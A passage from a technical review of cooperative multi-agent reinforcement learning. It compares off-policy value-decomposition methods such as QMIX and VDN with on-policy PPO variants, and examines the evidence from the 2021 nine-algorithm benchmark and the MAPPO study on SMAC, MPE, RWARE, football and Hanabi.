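Most research on value decomposition has worked on the first part, by designing networks that can represent more functions. In their measurements, the second part was larger than the first and did not shrink much during training, both for a Q-function over whole joint actions and for QMIX. This may help explain why their off-policy methods kept up with on-policy ones on the MPE Spread task with up to three agents but fell behind with more.

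Acting in the environment also corrects the error less reliably in a team. Each agent picks its action from its own value, so an overrated joint action only gets tried if the overestimate raises the individual values too. In a decomposed Q-function, a gradient step changes each agent's value in proportion to

(target − current team value) × (how fast the team value rises with that agent's value)

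QMIX's mixing weights are never negative, so a target that is too high pushes every agent's value up or leaves it unchanged. The agents become more likely to take the overrated joint action, and the next reward corrects the estimate. If the mixing function can have negative slopes, a target that is too high can lower some agents' values. The team then avoids that joint action, and the error stays in the targets.

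### Three repairs and their results

Li and colleagues propose three changes, which they apply to existing off-policy methods.

**Multi-step targets.** The algorithm can rely less on the guessed value by using more of the recorded rewards that followed. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the mix, where 0 gives the ordinary one-step target and values near 1 rely mostly on recorded rewards. The bound on the accumulated error is proportional to γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that factor is 99 for λ = 0 and about 40 for λ = 0.6. However, the later rewards followed from the actions of old policies, so a high λ makes the targets depend more on outdated behavior. In tests on SMACv2, high values sped up early learning but could end with lower win rates. The method therefore starts with λ at 1 and reduces it during training.

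The algorithm trains several copies of each agent's network and averages their estimates to compute the target. If the copies' errors are independent, averaging M copies divides the target's variance by M. Li and colleagues used eight copies on SMAC and SMACv2 and two on Google Research Football. Extra copies of the mixing network didn't help, because its inputs don't include the actions.

**Restricted joint actions.** In an MPE task with four agents and five actions each, MADDPG's critic has to estimate values for 625 joint actions. A small network compresses these into a short binary code, so the critic has far fewer values to estimate. In QPLEX, a method related to QMIX whose mixing weights depend on the joint action, the weights were kept between 0 and 1. Without this limit, the largest weights kept growing, and QPLEX's win rate collapsed after about 5 million steps.

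QMIX with the first two changes did better than plain QMIX on all 15 SMACv2 maps tested. The gains were largest on the maps where plain QMIX was weakest, such as 10 units against 11 and 20 against 23. On SMAC, the changes also improved MADDPG and a related method, FACMAC. Those improvements were clearest on the two hardest of the four maps, where plain MADDPG normally struggles to learn anything.

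Two control experiments support the explanation. Enlarging QMIX's networks without the other changes lowered its win rate, so the gain doesn't come from the extra parameters. Deliberately pessimistic targets, a common fix for extrapolation error in offline learning, also made results worse, which fits the argument that a team with QMIX's kind of mixing can correct its overestimates by acting on them.

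The repairs require extra computation because they involve training eight copies of each agent's network. More recently, *QSIM* (2026) tried to reduce overestimation by weighting Q-learning according to how similar actions are.

### What value decomposition can and cannot represent

Value decomposition makes the maximum over joint actions easy to compute, but it restricts the team values that the algorithm can learn, as the two-agent game shows.

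Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out the exact result of fitting VDN's sum of individual values to a dataset in which the agents chose their actions independently. In its simplest form, where every agent sees the full state, each agent's value for an action is

average target when the agent takes that action − (n − 1)/n × average target over all the data

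The second term is the same for all of an agent's actions, so only the first affects its choice. The first term is an average over the actions its teammates took when the agents collected the data. If the partner chose B in a fraction q of the samples, agent 1's average is 2 − q for A and 1 + 7q for B, so VDN prefers A whenever q is below an eighth, as IQL did. Although VDN learns a team value, its individual values become outdated in the same way as IQL's.

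QMIX is more flexible, but it requires each agent's ranking of its own actions to be the same whatever its teammates do. In this game, agent 1 should choose A if its partner chooses A, and B if its partner chooses B, so no QMIX network can reproduce the table. QMIX can only approximate it, and the closest approximation depends on how often each joint action appears in the data.

If all four joint actions are equally common, QMIX's closest fit in squared error gives 8 to the pair B, B and 1.33 to the other three, so the agents correctly choose B. But suppose both agents have settled on A and take a random action 5% of the time, a common exploration rate late in training. Each then chooses B in 2.5% of plays, and both choose B in only one play out of 1,600. The closest fit now gives 2 to the pair A, A and about 1.09 to everything else, including B, B, whose true value is 8. The agents therefore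 stay with A. The fit starts to favor A, A over B, B when each agent chooses B in less than about 3.7% of plays.

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that because agents explore independently, a coordinated joint action appears in replay batches only as often as the product of the agents' individual probabilities allows. Most of the loss therefore comes from cases where teammates failed to coordinate, and each agent learns to undervalue its part of the best joint action. Old data can help, because a buffer that still holds episodes from early training, when the agents acted almost at random, contains more examples of the best joint action.

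The mix of data can also determine whether learning is stable. Wang and colleagues constructed a game with two agents and two states in which VDN's values grow without limit, from any starting point, when the data come from a uniformly random policy and γ is above 0.8. If the data come from the current policy with little exploration, there are stable values that give the best policy, and learning converges once it is near them. They also proved that more expressive methods such as QPLEX always converge to the right values.

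They then trained VDN, QPLEX and QTRAN on the complete training history of a VDN run on SMAC. They expanded the observations to include the full state. VDN learned poorly from this data, while the two expressive methods, QPLEX and QTRAN, did well on the nine maps tested.

The proof assumes that every joint action has some chance of appearing in the data and that each round of fitting is exact, which may explain why Li and colleagues still found QPLEX unstable. In a large team, most joint actions never appear in the data, and a more flexible Q-function can more freely assign them wrong values. QMIX's restriction rules out some good solutions but also limits these errors, which Li and colleagues see as a reason for its robustness.

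### When rewards are rare

Zawalski, Michalewski and colleagues (2021) note in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that learning from victory or defeat alone, without rewards for damage, would be prohibitively hard on most SMAC maps. Sparse rewards are particularly hard for value decomposition because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the team reward trains only the team value. Individual values receive a signal only through the mixing.

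If one episode in a thousand earns any reward, a buffer of 5,000 episodes holds about five successes, and a random batch of 32 contains at least one in only 3% of updates. In the other 97%, every reward is zero, and the target is a discounted copy of the network's own estimates. If success also depends on several agents making the right move together, the undervaluation described above makes the problem worse. This may partly explain why QMIX fails on RWARE, where only a delivered shelf earns a reward, but on-policy methods also see few successes, so it is not a complete explanation.

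One response is to store successes separately. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, gave each agent a second buffer for its best past episodes and an extra reward for behaving as it did in them. In one of their test tasks, rescuers get a reward only if they all catch the same animal at the same time. All agents receive the same reward, so their second buffers fill with the same episodes and they all imitate the same joint success. This also reduces non-stationarity, because the agents' policies move in the same direction. The method learned faster and achieved better final results than the methods it was compared with, including some that train with access to all agents' actions.

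### Correcting old data in actor-critic methods

Methods with an explicit policy and a value function can also learn from older data if they correct for how the policy has changed since the data were collected. The best-known correction is V-trace, developed for a single agent whose experience comes from many machines at once and reaches the learner after a delay. Zawalski and colleagues extended V-trace to teams as MA-Trace.

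For every recorded joint action, the algorithm computes a ratio: the probability that the current policies give to the joint action, divided by the probability under the policies that collected it. V-trace limits this ratio to at most 1 and calls the result w. The training target for the value function is then

target = V(current state) + sum over later steps of (discount × product of the w values so far × w at that step × δ at that step)

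where δ is the one-step surprise from PPO's advantage estimate. If the current policies would rarely choose a recorded action, w is small, and the rest of the sequence counts for little.

The limit of 1 reduces variance but adds bias. Without it, the correction would be right on average, but its variance would grow with the number of agents and steps because the ratios multiply. Suppose each agent collected data by choosing between two actions with equal probability, and now chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. The ratio is 1.2 for one action and 0.8 for the other, and the mean of its square is 1.04. A sample's weight is the product of its ratios, and dividing the number of samples by the mean squared weight gives roughly the number of fresh samples they are worth. Over ten steps, the divisor is 1.04^10, or about 1.5, for one agent and 1.04^80, or about 23, for eight agents. The old data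 therefore loses about a third of its value for one agent and more than 95% for eight.

The limit keeps the variance manageable, but the value function converges to the value of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one. In the one-agent example, V-trace would evaluate a policy that chooses the two actions 56% and 44% of the time, while the current policy chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. A higher limit moves the evaluated policy closer to the current one but increases the variance.

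Researchers often skip the correction. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) combines uncorrected multi-step targets with a replay buffer for a single agent, as several earlier methods did, even though this introduces a bias that depends on the age of the data. *Policy as Data* (2026) finds, also for a single agent, that a short buffer gives noisy estimates while a long one biases them towards older policies.

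In 2021, Zawalski and colleagues tested MA-Trace on all 14 SMAC maps, with ten runs per map and 30 parallel workers collecting data. Without the correction weights, training was unstable and did well only on the easiest maps, although it was faster on the corridor map. With the weights, MA-Trace reached median win rates of 78% or more on 13 maps. It won no games on the remaining map, 3s_vs_5z, because enemy shields recover over time and the agents learned that they could collect more reward by wounding enemies indefinitely than by killing them.

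MA-Trace used about 300 million environment steps in a typical three-day run, and Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that it is less sample-efficient than the methods they compared it with. It corrects for the short delay between workers and learner, and they left extending it to much older data for later work. MA-Trace therefore gives little evidence that weights of this kind can make a buffer of thousands of episodes useful to a team.

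### Where replay still pays

Off-policy methods for teams may also reuse their data too little. The usual SMAC settings take one gradient step per episode, whereas single-agent methods often take one per environment step. In *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) took two or four gradient steps after each episode, each on a new batch of 32 episodes from the buffer. This raises the average number of times each episode is sampled from 32 to 64 or 128.

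The experiments covered VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on six SMAC maps with five seeds each. With four gradient steps per episode instead of the usual one, QMIX learned from fewer samples on all six maps, though it seemed to settle on a worse final policy on 3s5z and MMM2. The largest gains came on maps where the usual setting had failed. QMIX on 3s_vs_5z and VDN on corridor had win rates near zero with one gradient step per episode, but reached competitive win rates within 2 million environment steps when they took more. The sample saving in those cases is large, but its exact ratio can't be calculated because the standard versions never reached competitive win rates.

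With two gradient steps per episode, QPLEX learned faster on only three of the six maps, and four steps helped it on only two. In tests of VDN on MMM2, ratios above four gave poor results, possibly because the network overfitted the data it already had and stopped exploring well. The main averages also use the better of the two settings for each map, which somewhat overstates the gains. Part of the improvement may come from faster learning in general. On one hard map, doubling VDN's learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 did as well as two gradient steps per episode, though not as well as four.

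More gradient steps could not replace fresh data. When Xu and colleagues trained QMIX for 500,000 environment steps, extra gradient steps raised its average win rate slightly, but with 2 million environment steps, the same increase raised it much more. Taking four gradient steps per episode instead of one also requires four times as much gradient computation, so the researchers recommend the approach mainly for problems where acting in the environment is expensive or risky.

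## What did the nine-algorithm benchmark of 2021 find?

Finding out how many more environment steps PPO needs than QMIX takes experiments as well as theory. In 2021 Papoudakis and colleagues published a comparison of on-policy and off-policy methods on a set of tasks that extended well beyond SMAC. They knew of no earlier comparative study of recent multi-agent algorithms. They gave the on-policy methods ten times as many steps as the off-policy ones, an allowance that other researchers later copied and criticised.

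### Design

The study trained four off-policy algorithms (IQL, VDN, QMIX and MADDPG) and five on-policy ones (IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C, MAPPO and COMA) on 25 cooperative tasks. Six are two-player matrix games, four come from MPE, five from SMAC, seven from LBF and three from RWARE. Each algorithm ran on each task with five seeds, both with and without parameter sharing, for a total of 2,250 training runs.

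All agents on the team always received the same reward. Two of the MPE tasks were originally competitive, so a pretrained network controlled the opponent. In Tag, one of these two tasks, three agents chase a faster prey.

The researchers tuned every algorithm separately for each environment, using one task per environment. The tasks were Speaker-Listener for MPE, 3s5z for SMAC, 15x15-3p-5f for LBF (a 15-by-15 grid with three agents and five food items) and Tiny 4p for RWARE (a small warehouse with four robots). They trained each combination of settings with three seeds and used the best combination for all of the environment's tasks. In SMAC, which is slow to simulate, they tried fewer combinations and kept the learning rate fixed.

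The benchmark tested the agents at equal intervals during each run, 100 times in the matrix games and 41 times in every other environment. Each of the 41 tests lasted 100 episodes.

### The tenfold allowance

| Environment | Steps for off-policy methods | Steps for on-policy methods |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| MPE and LBF | 2 million | 20 million |
| SMAC and RWARE | 4 million | 40 million |

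Papoudakis and colleagues adjusted for the better sample efficiency of off-policy methods. They argued that the adjustment is fair because on-policy methods, which need more samples because they have no replay buffer, are "not generally slower" if the simulator is reasonably fast. They therefore assumed that computing time matters much more than the number of environment steps.

In an earlier version of the study, *Comparative Evaluation of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) explained more fully that on-policy methods batch their extra samples together, so both kinds make the same number of network updates. By default, according to *The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to the software released with the benchmark, IA2C plays ten episodes in parallel and then takes one gradient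 step on all ten. QMIX takes one gradient step after every episode. An MPE episode lasts 25 steps, so QMIX's 2 million steps make 80,000 episodes and 80,000 gradient steps. IA2C's 20 million steps make 800,000 episodes, which also give 80,000 gradient steps.

This reasoning fits A2C better than PPO. The 2020 version compared seven algorithms, without PPO. The final version added IPPO and MAPPO, kept the factor of ten, and trained both for four epochs on each batch. If IPPO and MAPPO collected data as IA2C did, each took 320,000 gradient steps in MPE, four times as many as QMIX.

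The factor of ten was an assumption of the design, and the study did not measure the gap in sample efficiency. Measuring it would have required training both kinds of method to the same score and counting the steps, or comparing them at several budgets. A tenfold allowance gives an on-policy method an advantage on a task where it needs only three times as many steps, but still leaves it at a disadvantage where it needs thirty times as many.

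A win for an off-policy method is easy to interpret, because the on-policy method did worse even with ten times as many steps. When an on-policy method wins, the algorithm or the extra data could be responsible.

### Results by environment

The table gives selected results with parameter sharing. The maximum return is the best of the 41 tests, averaged over seeds, and the average return is the mean of all 41.

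| Task | Algorithm | Steps | Maximum return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE Tiny 4p | MAPPO | 40 million | 49.42 | 40.17 |
| | QMIX | 4 million | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| LBF 15x15-3p-5f | IA2C | 20 million | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| | QMIX | 2 million | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| SMAC MMM2 | VDN | 4 million | 18.49 | 15.93 |
| | MAPPO | 40 million | 17.78 | 15.39 |
| | IPPO | 40 million | 11.37 | 9.97 |
| MPE Tag | QMIX | 2 million | 31.18 | 15.00 |
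| | MAPPO | 20 million | 18.52 | 13.78 |

The largest gap was in the warehouse tasks (RWARE). MAPPO's four robots delivered about 49 shelves per episode, at 1 point each, while QMIX's delivered almost none. All four off-policy methods scored near zero on all three RWARE tasks, as did COMA, despite its 40 million steps.

In LBF, the score is the share of the food the team collects, weighted by level. IA2C and MAA2C did best overall. Most methods learned something on the smallest grids, but on the 15-by-15 grids no off-policy method averaged more than 0.24, while MAA2C averaged between 0.59 and 0.92.

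In SMAC, the tenfold allowance of samples gave the on-policy methods little advantage. MAPPO's best win rate, averaged over the five battles, was 76%, against 73% for QMIX and 72% for VDN. The differences were larger on individual maps. VDN and QMIX each won 89% of their MMM2 battles and MAPPO won 73%, while on corridor IA2C won 80%, IPPO 82% and QMIX 53%. Results also varied widely by chance between runs. On 3s_vs_5z, MAPPO won 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of 43 points either way, so five seeds give little evidence about the order of the methods on that map.

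The clearest off-policy win was on Tag, an MPE task, where QMIX's maximum return was two thirds higher than MAPPO's after a tenth as many training steps. Without parameter sharing, QMIX still beat MAPPO, 26.88 to 17.96, but MAA2C, another on-policy method, nearly matched it at 26.50. On Adversary, an MPE task where two agents must keep an opponent from finding a target, the four A2C and PPO methods averaged between 9.6 and 10.2, ahead of QMIX at 8.1.

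In the matrix games, more data hardly helped any algorithm. In the penalty game, each player has three actions. The pair earns 10 if one player picks the first action and the other the last, 2 if both pick the middle action, and a penalty k if both pick the first or both pick the last. Every other combination earns 0. With k at −25 and a partner who acts at random, the first and last actions each earn (−25 + 0 + 10)/3 = −5 on average, while the middle action earns 0.67. Each learner therefore comes to prefer the middle action before it can find out that the other two can earn more. Over the 25 rounds of an episode, the middle action earns 50 and the best play earns 250. Almost every algorithm settled at 50 whenever k was −25 or lower, and all of them reached about 250 when k was 0.

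### Two metrics, two time axes

Papoudakis and colleagues reported the average return because it reflects both how quickly a method learns and its final performance. But they tested on-policy and off-policy methods at different intervals. In MPE, they tested QMIX every 50,000 steps and MAPPO every 500,000, so by the tenth test, for example, MAPPO had ten times as much experience as QMIX.

Suppose an off-policy and an on-policy method learn at the same speed per environment step. Each improves steadily from 0 to 20 over the first 2 million steps and then stays at 20. The off-policy method stops at 2 million steps, and its 41 tests average 10. The on-policy method continues to 20 million steps. Its first five tests give 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the other 36 all give 20, so its average is 18.8. The on-policy method scores nearly twice as high on a metric meant to include learning speed, even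 though both learned equally fast.

The maximum return has a different bias. It compares the best result of a short run with the best result of a long one, so it favours whichever method was still improving when its run ended. QMIX, for example, improved late on Tag. Its maximum is more than double its average, and the table can't show whether another 2 million steps would have raised it further.

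The learning curves don't settle the question either. The main figure plots all nine algorithms on a single axis that ends at 2 or 4 million steps, the off-policy budgets, although the on-policy runs were ten times as long. The curves compare algorithms at equal numbers of steps only if the on-policy curves show just the first tenth of training.

On RWARE Tiny 4p, the published figures don't show whether MAPPO was ahead of QMIX after equal steps. MAPPO's 41 tests averaged 40.17, with a maximum of 49.42. Forty-one tests at equal intervals imply one at the start and then one every million steps. If the first five tests, up to the 4 million steps at which QMIX stopped, had all given zero, the other 36 would have had to average 45.7, which is below the maximum. MAPPO could therefore have learned nothing by then, but the figures are also compatible with its having been far ahead.

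The same arithmetic gives a firmer answer on an easier task. In LBF 8x8-2p-2f-c, two agents on a small grid must pick up each of two food items together. IA2C averaged 0.97 out of a possible 1 over 41 tests, a total shortfall of about 1.2, or at most 1.4 allowing for rounding. The first test, with untrained agents, accounts for nearly 1 of that, so the four tests between 500,000 and 2 million steps must have averaged about 0.88 or more. IA2C had therefore mostly learned the task within the 2 million steps given to the off-policy algorithms, and its other 18 million steps added little. Over their 2 million steps, QMIX averaged 0.39 and VDN 0.64.

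### Explanations and the evidence for them

Papoudakis and colleagues blamed the failure of VDN and QMIX in RWARE on how rarely the team receives the reward that these methods have to split. The results don't isolate this cause, because IQL doesn't split the reward and also failed, with an average return of 0.33 on Tiny 4p, and all the off-policy methods trained for only 4 million steps.

The 2020 version contains a partial test, in which IQL received individual rewards, with a point only for the robot that made the delivery. IQL reached a return of about 13 on Tiny 4p, while VDN and QMIX stayed at zero with the team reward. The researchers then gave IA2C the team reward, and it still learned about as well as before. So a team reward doesn't prevent learning in the warehouse, at least for an on-policy method with ten times the data. In the final version, IQL had the team reward and learned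 almost nothing. This suggests that Q-learners struggle to attribute a rare team reward to the right robot, with or without a mixing network, though other settings also changed between the versions. Running QMIX for 40 million steps would have been a more direct test.

Comparisons within a class are more informative because both methods had the same number of steps. In such comparisons, the study found central information mainly useful when agents see only part of the world. MAPPO, which uses central information, averaged 40.17 on RWARE Tiny 4p, while IPPO, which doesn't, averaged 22.68. On 3s5z, MAPPO won 96% of battles and IPPO 17%. But IPPO had a higher mean win rate than MAPPO on corridor and 3s_vs_5z, which are also partially observed, so central information doesn't help in all such tasks.

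A second comparison, between A2C and PPO, shows what moderate reuse of each batch achieves for the same number of steps. In this benchmark, A2C uses each batch once and PPO uses it four times.

| Task (average return) | IA2C | IPPO | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE Tiny 2p | 2.91 | 12.63 | 3.20 | 15.42 |
| RWARE Tiny 4p | 10.30 | 22.68 | 14.39 | 40.17 |
| RWARE Small 4p | 2.45 | 9.19 | 3.48 | 18.12 |
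| LBF 15x15-3p-5f | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| LBF 15x15-4p-5f | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.39 |

PPO did two to five times better than A2C in the warehouse and clearly worse in foraging. PPO's four passes over the data alone may not explain either result, because PPO also uses a clipped loss and the researchers tuned the two algorithms separately. Still, the extra passes did not reliably save samples, even among on-policy methods.

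The researchers suspected that COMA's baseline fails to reduce the noise in its gradient. To test this, in the 2020 version they trained COMA on four tasks with five seeds for 120 to 160 million steps, with and without rescaling each batch of rewards to a standard mean and spread. Rescaling raised the returns and made them steadier on all four tasks, which supports the idea that noise was part of the problem but doesn't show that the baseline was its source.

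### Computing cost

The study used 138,916 processor hours, an average of about 62 per run, and no graphics cards. SMAC took far more processor time than any other environment, and training without parameter sharing took slightly more than training with it.

Papoudakis and colleagues also timed the simulators by running 10,000 steps of random actions on one core of a laptop processor. Multiplying those times by the training budgets shows how the tenfold allowance affects simulation time alone for the slowest task in each environment.

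| Environment (slowest task) | Time per step | Off-policy run | On-policy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC (corridor) | 2.49 ms | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| RWARE (Tiny 4p) | 0.80 ms | 53 minutes | 8.9 hours |
| MPE (Tag) | 0.49 ms | 16 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| LBF (15x15-4p-5f) | 0.26 ms | 9 minutes | 1.4 hours |

The argument that on-policy training is no slower than off-policy training depends on a fast simulator. It is most plausible for foraging and least plausible for StarCraft, where simulation alone adds a day to each run on the corridor map.

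Multiplying the same laptop timings by all the training steps in the study gives roughly 7,000 hours, or 5% of the total. This estimate is rough, because the cluster's processors were different and each SMAC run was counted as using five cores whether or not all of them were busy. But it suggests that most of the computing time went to running and training the networks. On-policy methods add to that time too, because their policies have to choose actions for ten times as many steps.

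The total leaves out the search for good settings, which may have taken more compute than the experiments themselves. In MPE, LBF and RWARE, the listed values allow 192 combinations for each Q-learning, A2C or PPO method. If the search ran every combination with three seeds, each algorithm needed 576 tuning runs on one task. The final RWARE results with parameter sharing took 15 runs per algorithm.

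### Reruns

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 25 tasks with equal budgets. The closest substitute is an earlier version of the study, which also used the 3s5z battle. The table compares the best win rates in the two versions.

| Algorithm on 3s5z | 2020 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 95% | 94% |
| IQL | 12% | 39% |
| MADDPG | 72% | 15% |
| IA2C | 0% | 72% |
| COMA | 1% | 81% |
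| MAA2C | 12% | 99% |

The same research group tested the same algorithms on the same map twice and got very different results for all of them except QMIX. The two versions differ in settings and in the number of seeds (ten in the first, five in the second), so the changes can't be traced to a single cause. They are larger than most of the gaps between on-policy and off-policy methods in the final SMAC results. In 2020, MAA2C, then called Central-V, scored about 2 on RWARE Tiny 4p against IA2C's 39, and the researchers attributed its low score to the large input to its central critic. That explanation no longer holds, because MAA2C did better than IA2C on the same task in 2021.

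*Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the benchmark's researchers, extended the comparison to ten algorithms on 25 tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) built on the 2021 benchmark's software to cover more cooperative tasks, some with image observations. On these tasks, many algorithms considered state of the art on SMAC and Google Research Football could do worse than standard baselines.

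## Can PPO match off-policy methods on the same number of steps?

Papoudakis and colleagues assumed that on-policy methods need more data, so they gave them ten times as many steps as off-policy methods. Yu and colleagues gave both the same number. In their results, first released in 2021 and published at NeurIPS in 2022, PPO scored about as well as the off-policy methods on most tasks, and often better. The size of its lead depends on when training stops and how well researchers tune QMIX.

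### The belief and the test

Results from off-policy methods in simulated single-agent robot control had convinced most researchers that PPO wastes samples, and COMA's weak results against QMIX suggested the same for teams. OpenAI Five had succeeded with PPO, but projects of that kind used tens of thousands of processor cores. Yu and colleagues thought researchers also avoided PPO because the settings that suit a single agent often work badly for a team. To test whether PPO wastes samples, they adapted the settings and ran their experiments on a desktop machine with one 64-core processor and one graphics card.

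| Environment | Tasks | Off-policy rivals | Environment steps per run | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | QMIX, MADDPG | Similar for all methods | 10 |
| SMAC | 23 battles | QMIX, RODE, QPLEX and others | Up to 10 million | 6 |
| Google Research Football | 6 scenarios | QMIX, CDS, TiKick | 25 million, or 50 million for two scenarios | 6 |
| Hanabi | 2 to 5 players | SAD, VDN | Up to 10 billion | At least 3 |

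RODE is a value-decomposition method in which agents take on learned roles. CDS adds an artificial reward to the game's reward, and TiKick starts from a model pretrained on recorded play. SAD is a form of Q-learning for Hanabi in which each player also sees the action its teammates considered best. Yu and colleagues ran QMIX and MADDPG themselves, but took the scores of RODE, SAD and VDN from earlier papers.

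For a fair comparison, they aimed to search equally many settings for each method. The published search ranges don't bear this out. Yu, Velu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials of The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, list these options for SMAC:

- MAPPO: 4 learning rates × 3 numbers of epochs × 3 numbers of mini-batches × 2 activation functions × 6 clip values × 2 initial scales × 2 network types = 1,728 combinations
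- QMIX: 4 learning rates × 3 soft update rates × 3 update intervals for the target network × 2 activation functions × 2 initial scales = 144 combinations.

Soft updates and fixed intervals are alternative ways of refreshing the target network, so QMIX has 96 distinct combinations of settings. The researchers may not have run every combination for MAPPO, but its final settings varied much more than QMIX's. They changed MAPPO's number of epochs, clip value and type of network from map to map. QMIX kept the same learning rate and update interval on every listed map, and only its initial scale changed, on four of them.

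### Scores after equal steps

On SMAC, the researchers tested the agents in 32 battles after each training iteration, took the median of the last ten win rates for each seed, and then the median over the six seeds. MAPPO beat QMIX on 22 of the 23 maps and tied on the other. On 12 maps the difference was at most 3.1 percentage points, which is one battle in 32. The large gaps were on a few hard maps. On 6h_vs_8z, where six Hydralisks face eight Zealots, MAPPO's win rate was 88.3% and QMIX's was 9.4%. On 27m_vs_30m, where 27 marines face 30, the win rates were 93.8% and 39.1%.

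In MPE, MAPPO and QMIX performed very similarly on all three tasks. MAPPO did better than MADDPG on Comm, where one agent has to tell another which landmark to visit.

The gaps were widest in football. The table gives the average percentage of attempts in which the team scored.

| Scenario | MAPPO | QMIX | CDS | TiKick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one (3v.1) | 88.03 | 8.12 | 76.60 | 76.88 |
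| Easy counterattack | 87.76 | 15.98 | 63.28 | – |
| Hard counterattack | 77.38 | 3.22 | 58.35 | 73.09 |
| Corner | 65.53 | 16.10 | 3.80 | 33.00 |
| Pass and shoot | 94.92 | 8.05 | 94.15 | – |
| Run, pass and shoot | 76.83 | 8.08 | 62.38 | 79.12 |

QMIX's scores here are weak evidence about off-policy learning. The supplement lists search ranges for QMIX in MPE and SMAC but none in football, where it used the same settings for every scenario. Its share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps, or 0.2% of a 25-million-step run, which leaves little time to discover how three players can score together. CDS is a more informative comparison. It matched MAPPO on the pass-and-shoot scenario and trailed by 11 to 25 points on four others, but it failed almost completely at corners.

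In Hanabi, a perfect game scores 25. The table shows average scores.

| Players | MAPPO | IPPO | SAD | VDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 | 23.87 | 23.83 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 | 23.69 | 23.71 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 | 23.27 | 23.03 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 | 22.06 | 21.28 |

With two players, the four methods score nearly the same, and MAPPO's lead over the off-policy methods, SAD and VDN, grows with the number of players. This lead may come as much from extra information as from on-policy learning. MAPPO's value function takes the player's own hidden cards as input during training, while SAD, VDN and IPPO don't get this information. With five players, IPPO scored below both SAD and VDN.

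Extra training tasks can also change how the methods rank. In an August 2021 summary, Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO matched SAD in two-player Hanabi with 2.8 billion fewer steps, but that a version of VDN with extra training tasks beat MAPPO. The published comparison excludes such tasks for every method.

### A ranking that changes with the budget

To compare with RODE, Yu and colleagues also reported their own methods' win rates at the number of steps RODE had used, which was smaller than in their full runs. The MAPPO results below are for the version with "pruned" inputs. Its value function takes the state of the battle and the agent's own observation, with duplicate features removed.

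| Map | Method | Win rate at RODE's step count | Win rate after the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | MAPPO | 51.6% | 90.6% |
| | QMIX | 82.8% | 87.5% |
| | RODE | 89.8% | – |
| 3s5z | MAPPO | 71.9% | 96.9% |
| | QMIX | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| | RODE | 93.8% | – |

At RODE's step count, QMIX beats MAPPO on MMM2 by 31 points, but after the full run MAPPO is 3 points ahead. QMIX had almost finished learning by RODE's step count and gained only 5 more points, while MAPPO gained 39. Over the same interval on 3s5z, MAPPO goes from 14 points behind QMIX to nearly 9 ahead. The other PPO versions started even more slowly on MMM2, with win rates at RODE's step count of 26.6% for IPPO and 28.1% for MAPPO with unpruned inputs.

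On every SMAC map except these two, MAPPO was either ahead of QMIX or at most 2 points behind it at the smaller budget. On corridor, MAPPO reached 93.8% at that budget, against 64.1% for QMIX and 65.6% for RODE, so PPO learned from fewer samples on that map.

Yu and colleagues concluded that, at equal steps, MAPPO was comparable or superior to RODE on 10 of 14 maps. In their tables, a result counts as level with the best if it lies within one standard deviation, so MAPPO's 75.0% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z counts as level with RODE's 96.8% because the standard deviations were 36 and 25 points. This rule makes it easier for a method to count as comparable when results vary more between runs.

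Their phrase "comparable sample efficiency" therefore refers to scores at the same number of steps, usually one large enough for both methods to have learned most of what they can. The tables don't show how many steps each method needed to reach a given win rate, and on MMM2 and 3s5z MAPPO clearly needed more than QMIX to get to 80%. The phrase also doesn't mean that learning took few steps, since the Hanabi runs used ten billion, a thousand times as many as the SMAC runs.

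### Independent PPO

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, had already found that PPO could compete with QMIX. They ran IPPO on 16 SMAC maps, tuning it lightly for each one. IPPO clearly beat QMIX on three of the hardest maps (corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z), where it made only one pass over each batch, and was competitive on several others. Yu and colleagues later judged these IPPO results worse overall than QMIX's.

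Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested that PPO's clipping protects agents from some of the non-stationarity that their teammates cause. Without clipping in either the policy or the value function, IPPO did poorly on all six maps they tested. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version didn't restore its performance, so clipping does more than slow learning down.

They also compared IPPO at 10 million steps with MAPPO results from an anonymous September 2020 manuscript. IPPO's win rate was 80% on corridor and 60% on 6h_vs_8z, while MAPPO's was 0% and 9%. Zawalski and colleagues cite a 2020 workshop paper by Yu and colleagues with the same title, so the manuscript probably reported early results from Yu's group. In the published version, MAPPO's win rates on those maps were 100% and 88.3%, again within 10 million steps.

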